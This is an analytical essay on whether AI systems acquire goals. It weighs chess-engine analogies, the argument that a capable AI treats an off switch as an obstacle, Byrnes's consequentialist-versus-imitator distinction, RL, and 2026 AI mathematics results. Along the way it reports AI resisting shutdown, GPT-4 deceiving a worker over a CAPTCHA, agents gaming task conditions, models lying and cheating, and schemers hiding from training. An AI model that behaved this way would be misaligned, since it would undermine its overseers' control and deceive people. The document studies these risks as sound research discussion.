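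## The reply that the comparison concerns results, not inner workings

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a chess engine because the engine keeps winning, and they don't claim that a language model works like one inside. They think what matters is that OpenAI's agents got past the obstacles in front of them, whether the agents searched for a good plan or followed learned patterns.

### Winning however the opponent plays

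Soares explained the idea in 2023 with the example of a chess program. If the program wins however its opponent plays, it is steering the board towards checkmate, as though it had that goal inside it. Soares counts this as a modest case of wanting in the behaviourist sense. For a clearer case, he borrowed Yudkowsky's example of a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals without knowing anything about its insides.

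In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about things that roll downhill. A rock has no wants even in this thin sense, because it stops in the first ravine it falls into. Something that kept changing course to avoid ravines, and so reached the bottom, would be acting as if it wanted to be lower. Pope's lake, which never digs out its own bed, is like the rock. The two sides agree about water and rocks but disagree about what it takes for an AI to start steering around obstacles in this way.

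Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *The Problem* uses Stockfish, a leading chess engine, as its main example of goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish always plays to win, whatever its opponent does, but it is very flexible about how. If the opponent spoils one plan, it immediately switches to another, and it prepares for trouble several moves ahead.

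Yudkowsky and Soares support ignoring the mechanism with the story of Kasparov's matches against Deep Blue, which they tell in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another of the book's online supplements. In 1989 Kasparov said no machine would ever beat him. They guess he expected a machine to play mechanically. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn to damage his position in the long run, and Kasparov thought it a wonderful and extremely human move. He had believed a computer could not make such a move because it did not understand pawn structure. Deep Blue did judge positions crudely, but it looked so far ahead that the consequences of a bad pawn structure affected its choices anyway.

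Stockfish finds such moves partly by other means. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions without looking ahead, and it plays worse without the network. It also plays much worse if it relies on the network and looks only one move ahead. Kasparov mistakenly reasoned that a machine without his kind of understanding could not produce his kind of move. A critic who argues that language models don't search, and therefore can't plan their way to a result, risks making the same mistake.

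But the 1996 match also shows why the mechanism can matter. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match by three wins to one. Afterwards he thought his biggest advantage may have been his ability to work out the computer's priorities. He avoided giving it a concrete target to calculate towards, and without one it played aimlessly. This weakness came from the way Deep Blue worked, and someone who knew only that it reliably beat strong players could not have predicted it. It was also temporary, since a stronger Deep Blue beat him the following year. So even if results are what matter, knowing how a system works can help people predict where its steering will fail and how long the weakness will last.

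### From long tasks to wanting

Soares was answering people who thought chatbots had made earlier warnings about agents with goals look wrong, because chatbots were capable but seemed to have no goals. Soares replied that the AI of 2023 was also bad at long tasks, such as big engineering projects or a series of novels full of foreshadowing, and that this weakness and the apparent lack of goals were more or less the same fact. MIRI likewise holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour.

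The inference starts from the claim that long real-world tasks run into obstacles nobody can list beforehand. A system that succeeds must therefore deal with them as they come up and return to the same target each time. A system that does this reliably wants the target, in the behaviourist sense. The skill is general, so it will also work on obstacles that people create, such as an attempt to switch the system off. The target may be neither what the developers trained for nor what the user asked for.

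The claim about obstacles is easy to support. Suppose that a project has fifty points at which something goes wrong, and that a system deals with each problem with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then finishes with probability

$$P = q^{50}.$$

This is about 0.5% at $q = 0.9$, 61% at 0.99, and 95% at 0.999. A system that usually copes will almost never finish a long project, so training a system to succeed at long projects means training it to very rarely give up or drift off task.

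It is also hard to see how a system could avoid the trouble by planning everything in advance. Suppose it must run ten experiments, each with five possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan would need a branch for each of 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million, whereas a system that considers the results as they come in has only ten to consider. Soares made this point against the hope of building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions and leaves the acting to people. Even in chess, no oracle could list all the moves before the game begins. Its users would have to keep coming back with the latest position, so the oracle would in effect be playing the game.

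Other alignment researchers asked why this should make the oracle want to win. At each step someone could ask which action would best serve the project, and the system could answer well without caring how the project turns out. One of them imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews the AI's actions an hour at a time and rates how promising they seem. An AI trained on those ratings might aim at a good rating for the next hour, or at something else, but it would have little reason to care about the result after six months. Companies seem to work like this too, since a firm can carry out a ten-year plan while most of its employees are thinking about their pay.

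Defenders of the argument answered that a company does contain wants, because its bosses arrange things so that employees want to please them. They also said that the combined system is what counts. A model alone may show no lasting goal, but when software repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out, the two together do keep returning to a target. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person who stands in the way of the project has to deal with the whole system, even if no single part of it has the goal.

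But where the target is stored affects who can change it. If an AI "wants" something only in the sense that it makes good plans for whatever its prompt asks, a user can change what it wants by writing a different prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't easily detect or replace. Soares's critics accused him of using "want" in both senses, first to say that a system that completes a long task wants something by definition, and then to say that a system that wants something will undermine attempts to control it. One of his defenders proposed leaving control out of the definition and asking separately how visible and changeable an AI's wants will be. This is clearer, but it means that an AI's success at long tasks doesn't settle how visible or changeable its wants are.

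### Whether an off switch is just another obstacle

MIRI's example of the danger is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To this AI, people who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. So is anyone who tries to shut it down or give it a new goal, because either would leave the ball at the bottom. The AI doesn't need an instinct of self-preservation to treat people this way, because it can't achieve its goal while switched off.

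This does not follow from reliability alone. A system that succeeds 95% of the time can still be stopped by some kinds of obstacle, as long as they account for no more than 5% of attempts in total. If people try to stop it in one attempt in a thousand, always letting them lowers its success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so its record would look almost identical to that of a system that resists. Human contractors are often like this. A good builder works around bad weather, late deliveries and a missing part, but stops when the client cancels the job.

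The argument needs a claim about how skills transfer from one kind of obstacle to another. MIRI says that long tasks require both a general ability to anticipate and get around obstacles and a disposition to keep going without losing interest. If a system learns these in a very general form, it has to learn separately to treat a cancelled job differently from a late delivery. Many of the obstacles in a real project are also other people's decisions, so an agent may get plenty of practice at working around refusals. Some of this practice could quite plausibly carry over to an off switch. But that is a prediction about what training produces, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "long task".

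By his own account, Soares offered even less support for the claim that the target will be the wrong one. He relied on Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, but used birth control as his example instead of ice cream. Aliens watching early humans, he argued, might have thought that people wanted to pass on as many genes as possible. A reader replied that the oldest surviving medical text, an Egyptian papyrus from around 1850 BCE, already contains contraceptive recipes, so attentive aliens should have realised that people wanted something else. The exchange suggests that observers may be able to work out a system's real target from its behaviour if they see it in enough different situations.

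### The flipped board

Chess looks like a bad example for anyone who wants to connect long-range planning with wanting. If a human opponent turns the board over, secretly swaps two pieces, or refuses to move the engine's pieces for it, the engine does nothing about it. It keeps calculating excellent moves until someone unplugs it, and it does nothing to prevent that.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post responding to MIRI, develops this into a general objection. After training, a chess program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't know that the positions it receives come from the same game. It doesn't protest an opponent's illegal moves, make illegal moves of its own, or look for more games to win. All of these would help a player who was really trying to win. A bigger network or more training on chess would not add any of them, because the training never rewarded them and any part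 of the network that considered the outside world would be wasted.

Suppose two scoring rules both give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but one also gives points for keeping the computer plugged in. As long as the program can only make legal chess moves, none of which affects the plug, both rules recommend the same play, and "it is trying to win" describes either program well. If the programs could also affect the plug or people, the same description would cover two programs that behave very differently. Nothing in the training favours the one that guards the plug.

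The objection leaves Soares with two options. Either a chess engine wants to win, in which case wanting in this sense is harmless and we can infer little from it about what a system will do in the world, or it doesn't, in which case a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything. Soares had partly anticipated this by calling the gap a matter of degree and saying that playing chess already shows some want-like behaviour. But an engine that plays better chess is no closer to noticing the plug, so greater skill of this kind doesn't seem to narrow the gap that matters.

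The same doubt applies to navigation software, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses as an example. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Review Part 1*, a blog post by a reader partway through the book, calls it a sleight of hand to say that the software wants to reach the destination. In the behaviourist sense, the software does want this up to a point, since it finds a new route whenever the driver misses a turn. But if the driver parks and goes to lunch, it won't try to get them back into the car.

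In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to the vocabulary. He sees a computer as a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions to turn input into output. He accepts that simple instructions can produce behaviour nobody can predict from the code. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide nontrivial questions about what a program will do. But he thinks people mistake their failure to understand a program for evidence that it has desires, and that the book "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

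One of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing. The question is fair because if following instructions rules out wanting in every sense, brains that compute would have no wants either. Another reader mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. Someone taking this stance only has to check whether the predictions come true, not settle what the system is really like. Treating Stockfish as though it wants to win gives accurate predictions during a chess game, but they fail if someone overturns the board. Fortnow's complaint is therefore strongest where Yudkowsky and Soares use a metaphor that has worked in one setting to make predictions about a quite different one.

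The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that the word "goal" causes confusion because people use it for two very different things. Animals, he says, have non-negotiable drives that persist across situations and belong to a self with an interest in its own survival. Digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. Natural selection produced the drives, because genes that did not promote their own survival disappeared. Even a moth with deceptive wing patterns benefits from the deception, in that its genes spread. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable when it deceives someone, and Boudry writes that it would stay idle forever if nobody prompted it.

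The last point is weak, because a guided missile also sits idle until someone launches it, and people still worry about what it does afterwards. Boudry's two categories also omit a goal that comes from a prompt and lasts only an afternoon, but that an agent pursues through many obstacles. One of his readers observed that AI systems were only chatbots until recently, that agents now pursue goals for an hour or so, and that the length of the tasks they can manage has been doubling roughly every seven months. Boudry's account of where drives come from also does not answer MIRI's argument about the off switch, which requires a goal and enough understanding to see how shutdown would affect that goal, but no evolved instinct. He gives good reasons to doubt that an AI would guard its existence for its own sake, but it might also do so to finish a job.

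### How much of the world the system can take into account

A reader of *Chess bots do not have goals* replied that nobody was predicting a dangerous Stockfish. MIRI claims that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the chessboard. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* agreed, and said the chess example counters two common beliefs: that AI can never beat people at thinking, and that it can never pursue one aim through a long series of steps. The employee thinks chess programs are safe because they are not very general, "not because they aren't pursuing goals".

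Rough numbers illustrate the employee's point. A chess move goes from one square to another, so there are only 4,032 possible pairs of squares (plus a few extra choices when a pawn reaches the far side). Somebody could check them all and confirm that none harms anyone. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token commands, which is too many for anyone to check one by one.

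The post's author was not persuaded that the number of possible outputs is what matters. If someone trained a language model to play excellent chess, the model could still write anything, but the author would not expect it to develop a desire to win that showed up elsewhere, because only good chess moves would have been rewarded. That expectation is reasonable when the reward is for good moves, but less so when the reward is for never losing and the model is free to choose how, because the safest way never to lose at chess is to refuse to play. One game-playing program did the equivalent in Tetris by pausing the game to avoid losing. It had no wide knowledge of the world, but pausing was one of its possible actions.

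To distinguish a chess engine from a worrying agent, it is more useful to ask what the system can represent and act on than whether it searches. Stockfish could look twice as far ahead and still not consider being unplugged, because its search tree contains only chess positions. A system that does no search and has only a large stock of habits might protect itself quite effectively if those habits covered computers, passwords and the people who run them. It also matters whether the system has learned to act on such things when they affect its task.

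Language-model agents clearly meet the conditions about representing and acting. Their training text describes off switches and the people who use them, and a scaffold lets them run programs and send messages. It is harder to tell whether they have learned to use this knowledge in pursuing a task. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's argument compared a language model to a chess engine whose game is storytelling. When a researcher describes a fictional AI about to be shut down, the model may resist because resistance suits the story, without caring about anything outside it. The same person admitted that stories cover far more than chess and connect with the real world in many more places, and that a model could do real damage by following the logic of a story.

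### Three meanings of "want"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three properties that can come apart.

- *Reliability within a task* means that the system keeps getting the result while the task goes on as expected, whatever obstacles the task itself contains.
- *Reach beyond the task* means that it notices and acts on things outside the normal rules of the task when they affect the result, such as the plug, the scorekeeper or the person who set the task.
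- *Persistence across tasks* means that it pursues the same aim from one assignment to the next, even when nobody has asked it to.

Stockfish is superhumanly reliable but has no reach or persistence. The argument from long tasks strongly supports reliability and gives some support to reach, depending on the kind of task. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to get a great television at a great price. This person wants the assistant to think of approaches they would not have thought of. The task has no board or list of legal moves, so doing it well already involves dealing with whatever turns out to matter. As people give agents longer and looser assignments, less of the world counts as outside the task, and an agent that ignored everything unexpected would fail.

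In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an OpenAI model that thought up a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The model, GPT-4, told the person that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls the popular version of this story, as told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, wildly misleading, because the researchers' prompt had told GPT-4 to hire a human. The excuse shows that GPT-4 could get past an obstacle while carrying out an assignment, but it is poor evidence that the model reached beyond the assignment, which already called for involving a person.

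Yudkowsky and Soares have better evidence in cases where AI agents changed the conditions of a task instead of solving it. They blame this on training that rewards any undetected cheating. A chess engine never changes the conditions of its task. In this respect, language-model agents are more like the imagined blender than like Stockfish, even though Stockfish is the one that runs an explicit search.

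Neither kind of evidence shows persistence across tasks. An agent may work tenaciously for one user and then just as tenaciously for another with the opposite aim. Boudry cites the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that developers increasingly build systems out of many models, each of which runs briefly on one small job, with no lasting entity behind them. In 2023, one critic of Soares predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without carrying any goal from one situation to another. MIRI points to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that planned more and acted more tenaciously than its predecessors. These observations are compatible, because a model can be tenacious during a task without keeping its aim afterward.

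People don't always have persistent wants either. Another commenter on Soares's argument compared many human desires to an apple pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Nobody thinks the business must fight for its own survival. Someone replied that the owner probably opened it for money, status or family, which are lasting wants. On that view, short-lived aims are a sign of longer-lived ones behind them. This may well be true of people, but it is much less clear for a language model, whose aims can come entirely from its input text. Byrnes, who distinguishes AI systems that imitate people from those that choose actions by their results, would expect the answer to depend on which kind the model is.

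Different warnings about AI depend on different properties. An AI that behaves well for months in order to gain power later must keep its aim across many tasks, or at least recover it each time. An agent that damages other people's systems to finish its work needs reliability and reach only until the job ends. The lack of a lasting aim protects people when a job takes ten minutes, because the next prompt replaces the agent's target before much can happen. It protects them much less when a job takes several weeks, since the agent has all that time to act on its target.

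## The view that the examples fit consequentialist agents, not imitators

An agent that works on a project for several weeks takes thousands of actions, and almost every possible series of actions would fail. If the agent succeeds, something must explain how it found a series that works. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, bases an argument on this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imaginary dialogue with an optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He thinks only two explanations work in practice, one that fits a chess engine and one that fits today's language models. He can therefore accept much of what the critics say about those models and still expect a later kind of AI to kill everyone. When Shapira pressed him for a number in early 2026, he put the chance of doom at 90%.

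### Two ways to find actions that work

Byrnes calls an AI consequentialist if it has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. (This usage is unrelated to the ethical theory.) He puts RL agents and planning programs in this class because their designers built them to maximize an objective by any means available. He is happy for such programs to play chess or design chips ruthlessly, but he worries about what the same algorithms do with looser objectives. If the objective is for a human to be happy, the search favors whatever makes happiness most probable, and forcibly drugging the human might score very well. Adding a penalty for lying would in practice discourage only the lies that are likely to be caught.

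The other explanation is imitative learning. Developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do in a given situation, and the system then does that. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes stresses how strange this is. When a person predicts what a friend will say, the brain expects sounds. To say the same thing, it has to send commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to translate the expected sounds into those commands. In a language model, the predicted word becomes the output, so the model copies people without being motivated to.

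Byrnes illustrates the difference between RL agents and imitators with a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts who watches Ahmed learns that queueing gets you ice cream, and will join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Byrnes thinks an RL agent would learn about kindness in the same way, as a fact about how people behave and what they respond to. An imitator picks up the kindness along with the skill, because human text contains both. Byrnes therefore agrees with most alignment researchers that the apparent niceness of models like Claude, especially before companies began using RL heavily, was probably not a front for a secret scheme.

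The thermostat and a missile guided by a formula fit neither explanation, because engineers worked out the right responses and built them in. Byrnes conceded to a commenter that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doesn't think anyone will get superintelligence that way.

He credits imitation with about 99% of what language models can do. He supports this with a somewhat made-up example of a model that has to write a difficult mathematical proof. Before any training, it would produce a correct one with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and RL on problems with checkable answers to 30%. In this example, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and later training about 8 times, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings.

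The choice of measure matters more than the exact figure. To a user, the last 8 doublings turn a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts into one that succeeds three times in ten. The number of doublings also doesn't show what kind of behaviour they favour. Byrnes himself suspects that RL on checkable answers favours systems that behave well until they have an opportunity to misbehave. He suspects this partly because users reported that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models.

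### Whether an imitator is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind defend the reassuring half of Byrnes's distinction, which concerns imitators. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and a highly advanced imitator should imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter do think some other kinds of AI are dangerous, including systems that choose actions to maximize reward.

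Most of the counterarguments Cohen and Hutter consider involve some part of the imitator taking over the rest. One, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that people reason about means and ends, so a model that predicts people must contain machinery that does the same, and that machinery will find that the best means to nearly anything is to control humanity. They reply that human planning is a bit lazy and doesn't use every resource in reach. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. Machinery inside the model might work out how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and spending money from a bank account, but no computers get made unless someone sends the emails.

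A scaffold can send emails, but it sends what the model writes, and a model that imitates people well writes the emails a person would have written. So their answer still holds for an agent, provided the imitation stays accurate.

They give a similar answer to the worry that a model might act as the villain in a story about a superintelligence. The human author of such a story couldn't write a working plan for taking over the world, so a model imitating that author couldn't either. This is less reassuring about smaller crimes, since plenty of people can write working instructions for those.

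They also consider a schemer hidden inside the imitator. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, and that job requires no intelligence. They expect training to replace the schemer with something simpler, or to use the capacity it takes up for something more useful, though they admit that this argument is not conclusive.

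All of this depends on the model imitating well in situations unlike its training data. Byrnes says models don't always generalize as people do, and mentions jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Yudkowsky rejects the word "imitator". In his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes "10,403 = 101 × 103" may only have had to multiply, but a model predicting what follows the equals sign has to find the factors. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment can look at the results, while a model predicting the paper has to work out what they probably were. Yudkowsky concludes that the prediction task does not limit a model to human intelligence, and that there is little reason to expect a system trained on it to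 think like a human.

He is right about the task, but a system can know more than a writer and still write what the writer would have written, as a model does when it correctly predicts a beginner's blunder at chess. His argument is therefore more relevant to how capable a predictor might become than to what it would do with that ability. Byrnes doesn't accept the argument, and calls the post even more pessimistic than he is. It also poses a problem for Byrnes's own argument, which depends on there being a limit to what imitation can achieve.

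### Either imitators are overtaken or they change

Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will arrive in one of two ways. In the first, language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, so they never get far beyond what people have already worked out, and another kind of AI, which will have to rely on consequentialism, eventually overtakes them. In the second, somebody takes language models far beyond human data, which Byrnes thinks is possible only by making them draw on consequentialism too. In both cases, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone first invents a way to prevent it. He thinks the first is more likely, and specifically expects an AI that learns roughly as the brain does.

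Several commenters asked how Byrnes knew there were only two ways to do impressive things. He answered that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. That is a fair reason to doubt that a third route is close, but not proof that none exists. One commenter suggested letting a model think for a very long time and then training it on its best work. Byrnes replied that the model would also be trained on its mistakes and would build on them in later work, until its output became nonsense.

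To explain what he means by going far beyond human data, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have in effect already done the same, inventing writing, science and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy with much the same brains they had in the Pleistocene and without anyone supplying training data. Byrnes predicts that current kinds of language models would produce nothing comparable.

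The most natural objection is that humans invent things, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent writing too, and if language models can't, they are just bad imitators. Byrnes answered with the example of a man called Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but Byrnes doesn't think it can learn how Joe got from one to the other well enough to do the same in a field that doesn't exist yet. If a thousand people kept diaries while they learned the subject, a model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not the general skill of making sense of something new.

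Byrnes proposed a test in the discussion of a follow-up post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). The test would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it to develop the subject further. Byrnes is confident that the model would fail, because ideas in linear algebra build on one another (understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices) and a language model has only a fixed number of processing steps for each word it produces. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that confused her at first makes sense after a few weeks. The model's parameters don't change, so it has to make sense of the textbook again for every word it writes, and any notes it makes are more text that it has to interpret in the same way.

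Another participant thought the notes could do more than this, because a model that reaches an insight late in its processing can write it down in plain words and start from those words next time. RL could train the model to write the notes that help it most. This participant agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought larger ones might pass. They also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. One reader of the exchange sided with Byrnes, then wondered whether a single architectural change, letting the first layer read the last layer's output for the previous word, would remove the obstacle.

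Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, but within months language models were producing new mathematics on a scale that neither side had discussed.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The clearest challenge to a ceiling on imitation concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding settings for $n$ on-off switches that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are $2^n$ possible combinations of settings. The exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for more than two decades, holds that any method needs time that grows like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. On October 16, 2026, an OpenAI model found an algorithm that beats this for every such $c$, and a computer-checked proof followed the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The exponent in the running time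 still grows, but more slowly than $n$. If it grew like the square root of $n$, for instance, increasing the number of switches from 100 to 10,000 would raise it only from 10 to 100.

Anthropic described its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* reports that Anthropic's model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day as OpenAI's. Neither model can have copied a human proof, because none existed. But if two systems independently arrive at almost the same argument, it probably doesn't go far beyond what people had already published.

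The 3-SAT result was one of many that AI produced around that time. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. People online soon confirmed that its formal version passed a computer check, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. Only about a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems were counterexamples, so most of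 the results required an argument rather than a search for an object that breaks a rule.

Language models have clearly gone beyond human data, if that means establishing things no human had established. It is much harder to tell which of Byrnes's two explanations accounts for this, because the models that did so had gone through both pretraining and RL, and some also worked inside scaffolds that tried and checked many ideas.

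In August, Anthropic reported in unusual detail that Claude had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Its first 650 ideas failed. A staff member who isn't a mathematician told it to try again, and his later messages were mostly encouragement, along the lines of "believe in yourself". Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

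Both of Byrnes's explanations fit parts of this story. Generating hundreds of candidates, testing them and keeping those that survive is a search, and most of it happened visibly, in text and scripts. But the candidates came from a model that had absorbed how number theorists write and think, and the successful idea combined two recent lines of human work with a paper from 2000. Claude's initial doubt that it could make progress is also what one would expect of an imitator, since Anthropic thinks Claude may have picked it up from training text about hard problems and the limits of AI.

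Other evidence suggests that much of the ability was already there. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI announced ten solutions in August, people gave some of the same problems to other models, without hints, and found that they could solve them too. Two earlier models, working in an ordinary chat window, solved the problem of whether a kind of infinite group called non-sofic exists, so the main obstacle in such cases had been that nobody had given the models the problem.

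Outsiders can't trace the source much further. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems and released no data on which problems the agents failed to solve. After OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

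Byrnes said that he would perhaps feel confused if RL produced answers that the pretrained model would reach with a probability of something like $10^{-100}$, however cleverly people sampled from it. Such a result might help to settle the matter, but the relevant probability is that of writing any correct proof, which is very difficult to estimate for a problem this hard. The probability of one exact text is a poor substitute because it can be tiny even when the proof is easy. If a model gives each word of a 10,000-word proof a probability of one half, the probability of that exact text is about $10^{-3010}$.

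His fallback is a narrower claim, made in the discussion of his follow-up post before the autumn results, that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. Solving a problem people have posed in a field they built is different from inventing the field. Some reactions to the autumn results support this distinction. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the exponential time hypothesis, told AFP that he would have much preferred a human to disprove it and explain their thinking, since the thought process is often more valuable than the solution (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

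Other evidence weakens even the narrower claim. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, and within a week human researchers had adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). A technique that other people can reuse adds at least a little to a field's concepts.

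The mathematical results do not refute Byrnes's claim about the sealed box. Most of the proofs took hours or days, and none required a model to invent a subject, master it and then invent another on top of it. But they make his first branch less useful as a forecast of when language models will stop mattering. He has already retreated once, telling Shapira that he no longer says language models will "plateau", because even chess engines keep getting better at chess. Shapira objected that a machine that can program anything hardly needs novelty to be dangerous, and might destroy the world without it. Byrnes called this a separate issue and encouraged others to work on it. He took some comfort from his belief that language models could not wipe out humanity and then run the world alone.

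### Whether pursuing results makes a system ruthless

Both branches end with a system that chooses actions by their results and has no scruples. People are an obvious counterexample, because they pursue results well enough to have built a civilization, and most of them are not sociopaths.

Byrnes agrees about people. He imagines a retired nurse alone in a blizzard with her dying daughter, where no one will ever find out how she behaves. He expects that more than nine in ten such mothers would comfort the daughter, and that their only reason would be that they care. In his view, evolution built this caring into the brain's reward system, and the human case suggests that a caring consequentialist AI is probably possible. Much of his research is about how to write such a reward function. He says that nobody knows how yet, and that it may only work for a creature that grows up in a human body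 among other people.

Language models may offer a shortcut, since they have already absorbed a good deal of human decency from text. One commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could give a model a good character, keep reinforcing it, and end up with very capable AIs that were simply nice. Byrnes doubts that the character would survive if the model kept learning by itself. Without people to correct it, the model would need another standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that standard would in effect be an objective. If each round of new learning carried as much weight as all of pretraining, human text would make up half the total after one round and 1% after 99.

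The commenter proposed including character training in every round. If it made up a tenth of the material each time, it would never fall below a tenth of what the model had learned since pretraining. This addresses the dilution, but the other nine tenths of the training can still outweigh it wherever honesty conflicts with getting results.

Another commenter argued that people evolved to be trustworthy because others are good at spotting fakes, and that AI developers could apply the same pressure with better tools, since they can watch everything a model does. Byrnes replied that someone with a ruthless drive to have as many grandchildren as possible could copy whatever a loving parent does, wherever it worked, and would lose nothing by faking the love. He thinks people aren't like this because evolution had no way to install such a drive and because humans are too poor at long-term planning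 to make good use of it. He expects neither limit to apply to a superintelligence. His reply assumes that nobody can read the AI's thoughts, but he is pessimistic even if developers can, because training away any scheming they find might only teach the next version to hide it.

Whether the examples fit language models will depend partly on what RL does to systems that start as imitators. Byrnes said he would definitely feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by RL alone on problems with checkable answers, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He would probably feel confused if a model still turned out decent after so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. Using more computing power for RL than for pretraining wouldn't be enough to confuse him, because the model would still have got much more from pretraining, and that might explain most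 of what it does.

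## Whether training on rewards makes a language model a maximizer

Companies now train their language models with much more RL than GPT-4 had received when Pope wrote about it. A single step of RL only makes rewarded outputs more likely, though textbooks describe RL as teaching a system to maximize reward, which suggests that enough RL would turn an imitator into something like a chess engine. The combined effect of many steps depends a good deal on how closely developers keep the model to its starting point.

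### One step of training

Most RL for language models uses some version of the policy-gradient method. The model writes an answer $y$, a scorer gives it a reward $r(y)$, and the learning algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(r(y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y).$$

Here $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer, and the last factor is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The step size $\alpha$ is small, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward of recent answers. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

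On average, these steps move towards a higher expected reward, which is $\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient of that sum is the average of $r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$ over answers the model itself generates. Subtracting $b$ makes the individual steps less noisy without changing their average.

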